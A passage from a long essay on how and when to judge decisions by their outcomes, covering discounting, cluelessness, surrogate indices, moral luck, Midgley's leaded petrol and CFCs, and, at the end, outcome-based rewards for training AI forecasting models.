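Here any discount rate above zero produces a definite answer, and some economists have used this to argue for pure time preference. Partha Dasgupta replied that a vanishingly small rate would be enough to give such sums a definite answer. The problem of infinite totals therefore can't justify a rate of 1% or 3%. The answer also may not mean much, since at 1% the total in this example is about 0.005, and it is positive only because the series happens to begin with a gain.

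Growth theorists found a way to compare some endless histories without discounting. HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* traces this "overtaking criterion" to Christian von Weizsäcker and Hiroshi Atsumi, both writing in 1965, and to a refinement by David Gale in 1967. In its simplest form, history A is better than history B if there is some year after which, for every later year T,

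sum of A's effects up to year T > sum of B's effects up to year T.

A history in which people gain 2 a year forever is therefore better than one in which they gain 1, even though both totals are infinite. The criterion also ranks doing nothing above the eighty-year policy, because doing nothing moves ahead in year 54 and stays ahead. But it cannot compare doing nothing with the decision whose effects were +1, −2, +4, −8, because neither stays ahead permanently.

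The ranking can also depend on the order in which effects arrive, which is awkward for a rule meant to treat all times alike. Suppose history A brings effects of 1.5, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while history B brings 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A's running total is always higher, by 1.5 after odd years and 0.5 after even ones. Swapping years 1 and 2, years 3 and 4, and so on in both histories leaves each with the same effects, but the history with the higher total then alternates every year, so the criterion no longer ranks them.

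Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) prove in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* that no formula can give every history a number that always agrees with the overtaking ranking. If human history is finite, there is a final total, but for a decision whose effects keep alternating between good and bad, the sign of that total depends on the year in which history ends.

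### Helping someone across the road

These examples all assume that somebody knows the effects. In a 2000 article, the philosopher James Lenman argued that we have almost no idea what the effects of our actions will be. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) set out his reasoning. Many actions affect which people will exist, and those people's lives have consequences of their own for as long as history lasts. The consequences anyone can foresee are "a drop in the ocean" by comparison.

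Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), shows how easily a small act can have lasting effects. If you stop to help an old lady across the road, the two of you slightly delay other people, some of whom were going to conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds is very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child and their descendants do is then partly a result of your help.

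Some philosophers have hoped that a decision's effects fade with time. Greaves rejects this because the number of people whose identity depends on the decision grows with each generation.

The good and bad effects won't cancel out either. She compares them to a random walk, in which each step is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The average distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps, from about 8 after 100 steps to about 80 after 10,000. The unforeseen effects of helping the old lady will almost certainly add up to something much larger than the help itself, and the total is about as likely to be bad as good.

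Waiting doesn't reveal what would have happened without a decision, which is a serious problem for the proposal to count all its effects. Eighty years later, a historian can see who was born but not who would have been born otherwise. If the right verdict on a decision is the total of everything it led to, nobody will ever know that verdict.

The problem is much smaller for decision quality, because unknown effects can cancel in expectation even though they don't cancel in fact. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a future dictator, but so might walking past, and nothing makes one story more likely than the other. If each has probability p and the dictator would cause a loss of L, the difference in expected value is

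p × L − p × L = 0.

That leaves the foreseeable benefit to the old lady, so helping her is the better choice.

Lenman objected that this relies on the principle of indifference, which tells us to give possibilities equal probabilities when no evidence favours any of them. The principle can lead to contradictions. If you know only that somebody is about to take a book from a shelf, you could give "red" and "not red" a probability of one-half each, or you could list ten colours and give red one-tenth. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but she argues that some version of it must be right. Almost everyone would give heads a probability of one-half for a coin they knew nothing about, and statisticians make similar assumptions when they interpret medical trials. The two stories about the dictator are mirror images, so applying the principle to them seems as safe as applying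 it to the coin.

Other effects have no such mirror image. Charity evaluators recommend giving money for insecticide-treated bed nets because the nets prevent young children from dying of malaria. Saving these children may also affect population size for generations. There are reasonable arguments that a larger population would be harmful and reasonable arguments that it would be beneficial. It isn't even clear whether the nets would make the population larger or smaller. The Green Revolution seems to have slowed population growth, but bed nets may work differently. Foreign money for health care may also make governments less likely to provide that care themselves.

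Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. There are definite reasons on each side and no agreed way to weigh them, so giving each side a probability of one-half would be arbitrary. She explores the idea that a reasonable person might instead accept a range of probabilities. Suppose that saving a child is worth 60, and that reasonable estimates of the expected later effects run from −100 to +100. The total could then range from −40 to +160. On one of the rules she considers, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better on every reasonable estimate. Giving money for bed nets and not giving it would then both be permissible.

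Philosophers still disagree about how far the problem extends. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than she believes. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues instead that unseen effects don't undermine ordinary judgments of expected value, and that the question of what matters is separate from whether we can keep track of it.

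The second view is persuasive for effects that nobody has reason to expect, but less so for bed nets, where the worries about population are specific enough to investigate.

### Six quarters instead of nine years

Officials who have to act before the late effects appear can try to predict them from early ones. Doctors do this when they use tumour size to estimate how long a cancer patient will live. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early results into one prediction. Their method requires data from an experiment with only early results so far, and data from people whom researchers have followed long enough to know both their early and late results.

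The surrogate index is the late outcome one would expect for a person, given their early results and background. Researchers calculate it for everyone in the experiment and compare the average in the programme with the average in the control group. In the simplest case, this amounts to

predicted late effect = sum over early measures of (effect on that measure × its weight in predicting the late outcome).

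Suppose that smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If older records show that each maths point goes with a 0.5-point higher graduation rate and each reading point with a 1-point higher rate, the prediction is

4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that the programme affects the late outcome only through the early measures. Once you know someone's early results and background, knowing whether they took part should not improve your prediction of how they will end up. The assumption would fail if smaller classes also improved children's behaviour in ways that tests don't measure. An index based on IQ alone would have missed most of what happened to the Perry preschoolers.

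Using several early measures makes the assumption more plausible. If a company judges advertisements only by clicks, misleading ones will look good. Also measuring how long people stay on the website removes some of this error.

A further assumption, comparability, is that early results predict late ones in the same way in both sets of data. In the example of smaller classes, an extra point in maths must predict the same difference in later results for today's pupils as it did for the pupils in the older records.

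Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme for welfare recipients that began in the 1980s. Its site in Riverside randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers tried to predict this effect using only the early results from Riverside. They used data on 13,725 people at three other Californian sites to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predict later employment.

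| Quarters of data used | Early effect on employment, taken at face value | Surrogate index prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index's estimate was already close to the nine-year result of 6.4. The early effect on its own was nearly twice the nine-year result, because the programme got people into work quickly and the control group later caught up. The index was also close for earnings, predicting a gain of $239 a quarter when the actual gain was $249.

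But nobody could have known in 1990 that six quarters would be enough. Three quarters of results gave an estimate of 4.2, and only the nine-year data showed that this was too low. Without the surrogacy assumption, six quarters of results are compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4, so most of the prediction's precision comes from that assumption.

Athey and colleagues could check both assumptions because they had the full data. Surrogacy held up well at six quarters, but comparability did not. Over the nine years, employment was about 1.1 percentage points lower among people in Riverside than among people at the other sites with the same early record. If this gap was the same for everyone in Riverside, it would cancel out between the programme and control groups, which may be why the prediction was still good. If it varied with people's early results, it could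 distort the prediction.

A cruder method is to multiply the early effect by a conversion factor. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how companies run experiments, calls this an "autosurrogate". Multiplying 11.7 by 0.55 gives the right answer for Riverside, but only someone with the nine-year data would know to use 0.55. No factor could have turned an early effect of zero on children's earnings into the gains that appeared later in the housing trial.

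Later tests in business have been encouraging. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared predictions with a company's actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, effects estimated from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Choosing policies directly by revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing.

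*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) examined 200 experiments at Netflix. It concluded that the index identified enough of the worthwhile changes to justify running more, shorter tests, even though waiting for the long-term effects would be more reliable. That makes sense for a company that can drop a bad change next month, but less so for a one-off decision such as a pension reform.

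The method can also fail when something nobody measured affects both the early and the late results. For example, people who already like a streaming service tend to watch more and to keep their subscriptions, so past records would exaggerate how much extra viewing keeps people subscribed. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a change could increase early use while driving customers away in the long run, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Researchers are developing versions of the index that allow for hidden causes, as in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026).

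All these tests covered nine years or less. To predict an effect fifty years ahead, researchers would need records of people they had followed for fifty years. Those people would have had different schools, diets and jobs from people today. The longer the horizon, the less likely it is that early results will still predict late ones in the same way. If researchers had built an index for the eighty-year policy from similar policies they had followed for only twenty years, their data would have included only gains.

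## Whether any date of judgment has authority over the others

No horizon settles every dispute, so people might instead try to agree to give judgments made at one date more authority than the rest. The obvious candidates are the date of the decision, when somebody had to choose, and the latest date so far, when people have seen more of what followed.

### The doctor and the three drugs

The argument for the decision date is that people can be guided only by what they are able to know, so it is unfair to judge their choices by anything else. The philosopher Frank Jackson supported it with an example that Mason discusses in *Objectivism and Prospectivism about Rightness*. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without quite curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell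 which is which, even by reading the medical literature carefully.

Suppose that a complete cure is worth 10, partial relief 8 and death −1,000. The expected value of A is 8. For B, and equally for C, it is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −495.

Jill should obviously give John drug A, even though she knows it is not the best of the three drugs. On the "Objective View", the right treatment is the one with the best actual result, so she can be sure that A is wrong. Smith's *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* also discusses the case as a problem for this view.

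The doctor who chose the probably painless procedure was unlucky, but Jill's choice can be criticised even if John improves exactly as she expected. A chemist who later analyses the drugs can still prove that another one would have cured him. The chemist would be right, but Jill could have predicted that criticism and had good reason to ignore it. Showing that a better option existed is therefore not enough to show that someone chose badly.

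Defenders of actual consequentialism can reply that their theory identifies which act was best, and that Jill is blameless for not choosing it. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't help Jill choose a drug.

Someone who holds the decision-date view can judge people by what they believed or by the evidence they could have had. Jill did her reading, so her choice was justified by either standard. If she had skipped it and missed a warning that B was poisonous, prescribing B would have been excusable only by the first standard. The second is better for judging public decisions, because otherwise officials could protect themselves by not asking questions.

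*Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991) uses similar reasoning to defend giving special attention to family and friends. People can predict how they will affect a small, familiar group better than how they will affect strangers. A planner could give the same reason for focusing on the next ten years rather than the next hundred. But this would not excuse the marsh council for ignoring the shrinking peat, because its engineers had predicted it.

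### Two inventions by Thomas Midgley

Thomas Midgley, an American engineer, helped create two products that most of the world later banned. In 1921, at General Motors, he found that a little tetraethyl lead in petrol stopped engines from knocking, a fault in the way fuel burns that wastes power. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. The following year, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey became delirious and died of lead poisoning. Midgley had already taken time off to recover from lead poisoning.

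The US Surgeon General held a conference on the danger of leaded gasoline in May 1925, after the manufacturer had suspended sales. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead from exhausts would poison the public so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before anyone noticed. Alice Hamilton, a leading expert on industrial poisons, also objected. The companies treated the workers' deaths as a factory safety problem.

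A committee then examined about 250 men, mainly drivers and garage workers. It reported in January 1926 that it found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. It also warned that wider use over many years might cause harm that its short study could not detect, and asked for further research. For decades, scientists paid by the industry did most of that research. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. By then researchers had linked even low exposure to lead with lower intelligence in children.

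In 1928 Midgley and his colleagues turned to refrigerators, which used poisonous gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride. Leaks had killed people. The team proposed using a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), a gas that doesn't burn and is barely toxic. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated this by breathing some in and blowing out a candle with it.

The harm came from the same stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen. They last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, thirty years after Midgley died. A year earlier, James Lovelock, who had detected CFCs in air over the Atlantic, had written that they posed no conceivable hazard. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit CFCs.

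The decisions to introduce CFCs and leaded gasoline might look alike when judged only by their outcomes, but they differ when judged by the evidence available at the time. In 1928 CFCs replaced known poisons, and nobody had a reason to suspect the ozone layer was at risk. In 1925 everyone knew that lead was poisonous, experts had described how it would reach the public, and Midgley had shown that alcohol also prevented knocking, although drivers would have needed much more of it.

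The 1926 committee is easier to defend than the companies, since the men it examined seemed healthy and it admitted the limits of its study. The more serious failure was putting lead into city air and leaving the follow-up largely to the companies selling it. Those who fought limits on CFCs as the evidence grew after 1974 cannot use Midgley's excuse that the harm was unknown, because each year of further production was a new decision, made with more evidence available than the year before.

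### Gauguin's paintings

Some decisions seem impossible to judge until their results are known. Bernard Williams gives an example in "Moral Luck" (reproduced by Information Philosopher). A painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, cares about his family but leaves them in the hope of becoming a great artist. He can't know whether he has the talent. Williams holds that "the only thing that will justify his choice will be success itself".

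It is hard to state a rule that would have justified Gauguin in advance. A rule that great artists may leave their families is useless to someone who doesn't yet know whether he is a great artist. If the rule also covers people merely convinced of their greatness, then self-delusion can justify leaving. Williams ridicules the requirement that the conviction be reasonable by asking whether Gauguin should have consulted professors of art.

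Not every failure would prove Gauguin wrong. If an injury on the way to Tahiti had stopped him from painting, his family would have suffered for nothing, but he would never have learned whether he had been right. If he had painted for years and the pictures were poor, the project itself would have failed. The same distinction is useful for policies. If a war had interrupted the WHO campaign against malaria, we would have learned little about the plan from its failure, but the campaign actually met resistant mosquitoes, which showed a weakness in the plan.

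Thomas Nagel's "Moral Luck" (1979) is a reply to Williams's paper of the same name. Both papers challenge what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry "Moral Luck" calls the Control Principle, that we can be morally assessed only for what depends on factors under our control. Nagel points out that we constantly break this principle. A driver who has neglected his brakes has little to blame himself for if he gets home safely. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he blames himself for the child's death, although his negligence was the same.

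In such cases, Nagel suggests, people seem to follow a rough formula:

blame = fault × seriousness of the outcome.

The formula, which multiplies damage by fault, fits Midgley's products quite well. His fault in 1928 was almost zero, so he gets almost no blame for CFCs, however much damage they did. Lead did so much damage that even moderate fault produces a great deal of blame. But Nagel offers this as a description of how people judge, and he finds the practice hard to defend, because the driver had no control over whether the child was in the road. If we ignore everything outside people's control, there may be nothing left to judge, since their temperaments and the situations they face are also matters of luck. He thinks that in a sense the problem has no solution.

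Still, outcomes can affect a verdict without giving later judges any special authority. Nagel imagines someone who has left a baby in a running bath and is racing upstairs. This person already knows that leaving the baby was terrible if the baby has drowned and merely careless if not. On opening the bathroom door, they learn only which judgment applies. Anyone could have made both judgments beforehand, which is why Nagel calls such verdicts "objective and timeless".

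Nagel applies the same test to Gauguin. If success justified him morally, Gauguin could have said before leaving that he would be justified if he became a great painter and unforgivable if he did not. Nagel doubts this and concludes that Gauguin's later satisfaction need not be a moral judgment. Williams answers that a justification can be real even if the people wronged may properly refuse to accept it. In politics, he says, we can approve of a choice and its result while recognising that the people it cheated or injured have a just complaint.

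Even if Williams is right about Gauguin, governments can take little from his argument. Williams himself notes that a trustee may not gamble with children's money, even when all the profits would go to the children, and that winning does not remove the objection. A government that sterilises its citizens, or a company that puts lead in the air they breathe, is much more like the trustee than like Gauguin.

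### What nobody could write in 1618

The philosopher Arthur Danto gave a different reason for thinking that the past looks incomplete until later. *What did Danto show?*, a critical paper on his work, describes his "Ideal Chronicler", who knows everything that happens as it happens and writes it down. Even the Chronicler could not have written in 1618 that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody knew how long the war would last. Danto used the term "narrative sentences" for statements like this, which describe one event by referring to a later one.

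"Midgley's team took the first step towards the ozone hole in 1928" is a narrative sentence. It is true, but a record from 1928 could not have contained it because it refers to a later event. The philosopher Roth describes the truths about a past time as a stock that grows as such sentences become available. Later judges can therefore describe a decision in ways unavailable to earlier judges.

Later judges can describe more of a decision's effects, but that doesn't show that earlier judges were wrong. Someone who wrote in 1930 that Midgley had found a safer gas for refrigerators was correct, and the claim is still true. The later description adds an effect of the gas without changing what Midgley could have known.

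*What did Danto show?* argues that historians are not alone in this position and separates two obstacles that Danto's admirers often combine. Sometimes the facts are not settled yet. When a group of animals splits off from the rest, no biologist can tell whether a new species has started to form until many generations later. At other times the facts are there but people lack the concept they need. Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley in 1831, and neither noticed the scratched rocks and stranded boulders that glaciers had left all around them.

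Blame depends partly on whether gathering more information at the time could have revealed the harm. More animal tests on CFCs in 1928 would not have helped, because the damage lay in the future and chemists had no theory of how these gases could affect ozone. The sale of leaded petrol has no such excuse, because doctors already understood lead poisoning and could have measured lead in the blood of city children as traffic grew.

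### The case for the latest judge

The argument for giving the latest judgment authority over earlier ones has three premises:

1. Later judges know more about what a decision caused.
2. Judges who know more about what a decision caused judge it better.
3. When two judgments conflict, the better one should prevail.

On this argument, the latest judgment should prevail. That explains why few people would now consult an expert from 1950 about DDT. The third premise is hard to deny, but the first two are weaker than they seem.

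Later judges usually know more, but evidence also disappears. Witnesses die, leaving fewer people who can correct a famous story as Nixon's interpreter did. The comparison needed to interpret an outcome can also disappear. By the last follow-up of the Cambridge-Somerville men, a simple count of deaths no longer showed the harm that Joan McCord had found in the 1970s.

This can be repaired by requiring the later judge to have the earlier evidence too. But then the better-informed judge prevails, whatever the date.

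The second premise is true of facts but doubtful for values. Harman (2009), in *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, compares two similar principles. Under the first, if you reasonably expect to hold a belief later, and your evidence then will be at least as good as it is now, you should hold it already. The second applies the same rule to preferences. Harman thinks the first may be true, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given event doesn't change. She rejects the second because what it is reasonable for people to prefer can change as their lives and attachments change, even if they have learned nothing that bears on which option was better.

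Standards can also change for the worse. Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, examines six ways of understanding how success might justify Gauguin and finds problems with all of them. One problem is that a person may stop regretting a decision merely because they no longer care about the people it hurt. Lang also imagines a Gauguin whose paintings come to little. He is disappointed at first, but stops regretting his choice after deciding that the attempt was what mattered. If a new outlook were enough to justify the decision, he would be justified despite failing by his original standard. The same suspicion should apply to a ministry that misses its target and then decides it had been pursuing something else.

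Sometimes the later standard is better. Reproductive rights, for example, are a better standard than population control for judging forced sterilisation, but the reasons for preferring reproductive rights were just as good in 1983. If the latest date had authority because it is the latest, and most governments returned to population control in 2100, they would have refuted the Cairo conference merely by coming after it.

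The argument for deferring to the latest verdict also applies to every later date. In 1970 it would have supported the verdict that Perry Preschool had failed. Today it supports the opposite verdict, which would in turn have to give way to one made in 2060. Using the best judgment so far, as scientists do, is a sensible way to treat evidence, but it makes the latest verdict provisional and gives no reason to accept the latest values along with the latest facts.

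### People who are glad it happened

Later judges may also owe their children, their characters or their own existence to the decision they are judging. Harman discusses a fourteen-year-old who is considering having a baby. The girl knows that she would love the child and be glad to have conceived. Those feelings would be reasonable, but she should still wait. If she waits, she will probably have a different child in her twenties, and then she will be glad about that.

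Her future gladness can't help her choose, because she can expect it whichever choice she makes. It doesn't even show that both choices are reasonable. The case is awkward for later judges because the young mother need not be confused. She can admit that waiting would have been better for her in almost every way and still prefer the life that contains her child. At fourteen she does not yet love any such child, so she lacks that reason to prefer conceiving.

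Attachment to someone's character can have the same effect. Harman gives the example of parents who decide against a cochlear implant, a device that would let their deaf baby hear. Twenty years later they love an adult whose friendships and personality deafness has helped to shape, and they don't wish they had chosen differently. Harman argues that this preference is reasonable but doesn't show that they chose well. She admits it is controversial to claim, as she does, that hearing would have been better for the child. Her main point doesn't depend on that claim, since the parents' love for the adult could not have been a reason for their choice before that person had developed.

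The young Chinese adults who grew up as only children are in a similar position. They may reasonably be glad of the families they had, but that would not count much in favour of the one-child policy.

R. Jay Wallace's *Précis of The View from Here* (2016) distinguishes regret, which includes a preference that something in the past had gone differently, from affirmation, a preference that it had not. Under what Wallace calls the affirmation dynamic, people who affirm their child's existence are committed to affirming whatever was necessary for it, even if that includes a wrong decision. On his view, if a Gauguin can't regret leaving his family, that doesn't show he was right to leave.

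Wallace argues that the dynamic extends beyond people's own decisions, so that those whose lives centre on expensive activities are committed to affirming the unjust social history that made these activities possible. Wars and other atrocities affected who met and therefore who was born, so loving almost anyone alive today may commit us to affirming some of those atrocities. Wallace accepts this conclusion and calls it a modest form of nihilism. One could resist it by denying that loving a person requires any overall preference about the past. Even if he is right, his argument is a reason to distrust affirmation as a verdict, since by the same reasoning we would affirm almost any catastrophe that happened long enough ago.

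Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) explains why the problem grows with time. Parfit asks how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. He also imagines a community that can either conserve its resources or use them up. Using them up makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. The choice also changes how people live, and so who has children with whom. Eventually everyone alive owes their existence to the policy. If their lives are worth living, none of them can say that conservation would have been better for them.

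Parfit still thought the community had a strong reason to conserve, because the people who would have lived if it had done so would have been better off. A policy can therefore be bad even if it leaves no victims who can complain and later generations are grateful for it.

This point does not apply to every decision. Many of the children who breathed lead in 1970 might never have been born in a world without cars, but they were already alive when companies decided that year to keep selling leaded petrol. They could complain that this decision harmed them.

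Attachment does not undermine every later judgment, either. Harman mentions a stricter test that her examples do not refute. If people would reasonably be glad to have done something, and would reasonably regret not having done it, that may be a good reason to do it. Randomised trials allow a rough version of this test, because researchers can ask people in both groups. With a national policy, there is no group that lived under the alternative to ask.

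### Three questions about leaded petrol

If no date has general authority, judges at different dates might be answering different questions. People who argue about an old decision may want to know whether somebody was at fault, whether the decision did more good than harm, or whether to continue with it now, and each of these questions requires different evidence.

| Question | Evidence needed | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
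|---|---|---|---|
| Were the decision-makers at fault? | What they knew or could have found out at the decision date | Largely yes, especially for neglecting independent follow-up | No in 1928, but increasingly yes for those who resisted limits after 1974 |
| Was the decision good? | The best evidence available now, with a stated horizon, counterfactual and standard | No | Disputable, since safer refrigeration has to be weighed against damage to the ozone layer |
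| Should it continue? | The best present forecasts of continuing and of stopping | No | No |

This division resolves many apparent conflicts. Someone who defends Midgley's work of 1928 and someone who supports the 1987 limits on CFCs do not disagree. The answers can also differ for a single policy. Draining the marsh lost money over sixty years, so it was a bad decision financially. But now that families live there, the town may still be right to keep pumping, because the alternative is to flood or move them.

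Whether someone was at fault for a decision depends on the evidence available when they made it, but this doesn't give people who lived at that time any authority to judge it. A historian who can read a company's private letters may understand what its managers knew in 1925 much better than the public did then. The best judge of an old decision can therefore be someone who comes much later and is careful about which evidence they use.

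Neither separating the questions nor choosing a date settles disagreements about values, such as those over the one-child policy. People need to argue about the values themselves to settle those.

### One prize and one vote

A more practical objection is that reward and blame often require a single answer, and saying that the answer depends on the question doesn't provide one. A court must convict or acquit, and a prize committee must award the prize or withhold it.

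The purpose of the reward or penalty often determines which question matters. Blame should depend on fault, but compensation can be based on harm even where nobody was at fault. Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and still feels that he ought to do something for the family. We would think less of a driver who didn't feel this, though we wouldn't punish him. The law combines fault and harm when it punishes murder more severely than attempted murder. Nagel observes that the difference between the two crimes can depend on whether a bird flew into the path of the bullet.

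Prizes for discoveries usually reward success. Nagel remarks that nobody wins a Nobel Prize for brilliant reasoning that turns out to be wrong. Paul Müller won his for discovering how well DDT kills insects, a finding that was still true after *Silent Spring* was published. The prize did not prove that farmers should spray DDT everywhere, which is a separate question.

Some decisions have to combine the answers. Voters may think that a government chose sensibly, was unlucky and should now change course, but they each have only one vote. No rule about dates settles how much weight each of these opinions should get. The purpose of the vote helps a little. An election chooses who will make the next decisions, so how well the government reasons and whether it is willing to change course should count for more than its bad luck. Voters who can't see how ministers reached their decisions have to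 rely more on results, and will sometimes dismiss a good government because of an outcome it could not have prevented.

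## What this means for grading AI systems by outcomes

Developers who train AI systems have to reduce their whole judgment of an answer to a single number, the reward. They have to do this many thousands of times, usually before anyone knows how the answers turned out. Some researchers now get the reward from real events instead of from raters.

### A forecast one evening and a reward the next

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, trained language models on events that had not happened yet. Every day their software collects possible events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. Another language model removes questions that are trivial, unsafe to publish or impossible to settle objectively. From the 2,000 or so that remain, the software picks 500 on a spread of subjects.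 It then follows a fixed timetable:

1. At 20:00 the model receives the questions. It has to search the web at least once for each, and then state the probability that the event will happen.
2. The software stores the forecast, along with the searches and what they found.
3. At 20:30 the next day, the software looks up what happened.
4. It fills in the reward for each stored forecast, and training makes the better-rewarded forecasts more likely.

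The reward is the negative of the Brier score, a standard measure of error in forecasts:

reward = −(forecast − result)²,

where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose the model gives the Dallas temperature a 70% chance of falling in the range. If it does, the reward is −(0.7 − 1)² = −0.09. If it doesn't, the reward is −(0.7 − 0)² = −0.49.

This rule rewards honesty in the long run. If 70% is the right probability given the evidence, a model that says so has an average penalty of

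0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

A model that exaggerates by forecasting 90% has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as a model that cautiously forecasts 50%. On any single question, though, the exaggerated forecast may do better. If the temperature falls in the range, its penalty is only 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecast of 70%. Each reward is therefore fully exposed to the luck of one outcome, and the method works only because there are hundreds of questions a day. The model also answers each question four times, and training favours the attempts that score better than the average of the four. This removes some of the effect of luck, because all four attempts are scored against the same outcome.

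Han and colleagues trained three small open models for eight days and tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose, and the Brier score improved. Calibration also improved, meaning that events a model gave a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time. The trained models also did better on a harder test with multiple-choice and numerical questions, and on some days beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with web search. But eight days is a short trial, and because the models could look up the odds on betting sites such as Polymarket, some of the improvement may come from learning to find other people's forecasts.

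### Outcomes that are already known

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) avoided the daily wait by using events that had already happened. They chose a cutoff date for each question and showed the model only news published by then. A separate model, which could read later news, determined the result. The events came a few days to several weeks after the cutoff. The training set had 5,120 questions with cutoffs from July 2024 to January 2025, and all the test questions came later.

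The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong forecast made with 99% confidence gets about twice the penalty of one made with 70% confidence under the Brier score, and nearly four times the penalty under the logarithmic score.

The results on 293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, were as follows (lower is better in both columns):

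| Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before this training | 0.247 | 0.22 |
| The same model, taking the median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-235B, a model about seven times as large | 0.211 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B after this training | 0.179 | 0.10 |

Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, so the model was hardly better than that before training. The improvement was large and carried over to questions people wrote for another purpose.

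Developers can't easily use the same method for long horizons by asking a model about the 1990s and grading it on what has happened since. Turtel and colleagues used only events that took place after the model's original training data ended, because otherwise the model might reproduce the answer from that data. Training a model on thirty-year forecasts in this way would require one whose original training data included nothing written in the past thirty years.

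### What the timetable leaves out

FutureWorld uses only questions about events expected to be settled by the following day. If the software can't find an answer at 20:30, it discards the question. Over five days, it discarded an average of 36% of questions, about 180 out of 500. Some results appeared late on the source website, and some events had been postponed or cancelled. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they lose useful information this way.

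Discarding questions can also bias a model's forecasts. Suppose that 100 companies each try to launch a product. Sixty succeed and announce it the same day. Forty fail, and half of those wait a week before admitting it. The software discards the 20 late failures, which leaves 60 successes among 80 results. A model that learns perfectly from those results will give each launch a 75% chance of success when the true rate is 60%. If the developers test it on questions filtered in the same way, they will not notice the error.

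The choice of subjects matters even more. A model rewarded only for predicting next-day events gets plenty of practice at forecasting temperatures, prices and football matches, but none at predicting whether an irrigated district will run out of groundwater. Early verdicts on DDT and Perry Preschool also neglected some effects, but historians can return to those later, whereas a question discarded from training never affects the model.

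Waiting longer reduces the problem. For their public benchmark, Han and colleagues look up answers after two days instead of one, so that more questions have an answer. Turtel and colleagues accept delays of several weeks, although they too drop events they can't settle with confidence. Both delays are far shorter than the decades that diabetes took to appear after the Green Revolution.

### The case for learning from consequences

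In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argue that AI systems should learn from the effects of their actions, not only from forecasts. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes an earlier essay in which Sutton argued that the biggest advances in AI came from machines that used massive computing power to improve themselves, with little built-in human knowledge.

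Silver and Sutton call ordinary ratings "prejudgement", because an expert approves or rejects an action without seeing its effects. A system trained on these ratings can't discover a strategy that its raters undervalue, and it may inherit their mistakes. If developers had trained a model on expert answers a thousand years ago, it might have explained physics in terms of gods, and only experiments could have corrected it.

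Silver and Sutton propose "grounded" rewards, which come from measurements of what happened. A health assistant could earn its reward from the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a Spanish tutor could earn it from exam results. People's reports also count if they describe an effect. For example, someone who has eaten a cake is a better judge of the recipe than an expert who has only read it. A second neural network would choose and combine the measurements that fit the user's goal, and feedback on the user's satisfaction would correct that network over time. Silver and Sutton expect such systems to work for months or years, so a step with no immediate benefit could still earn a reward if it helped later.

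Consequences are better evidence than a rater's first impression, as the simulated shop with the 8K televisions showed. But when a reward is based on consequences, someone still has to choose which ones to measure and when to judge them. An agent rewarded in 1950 for reducing malaria would have recommended spraying DDT, and case numbers would have confirmed its advice for years. DDT also thinned birds' eggshells, but that would not have affected the reward.

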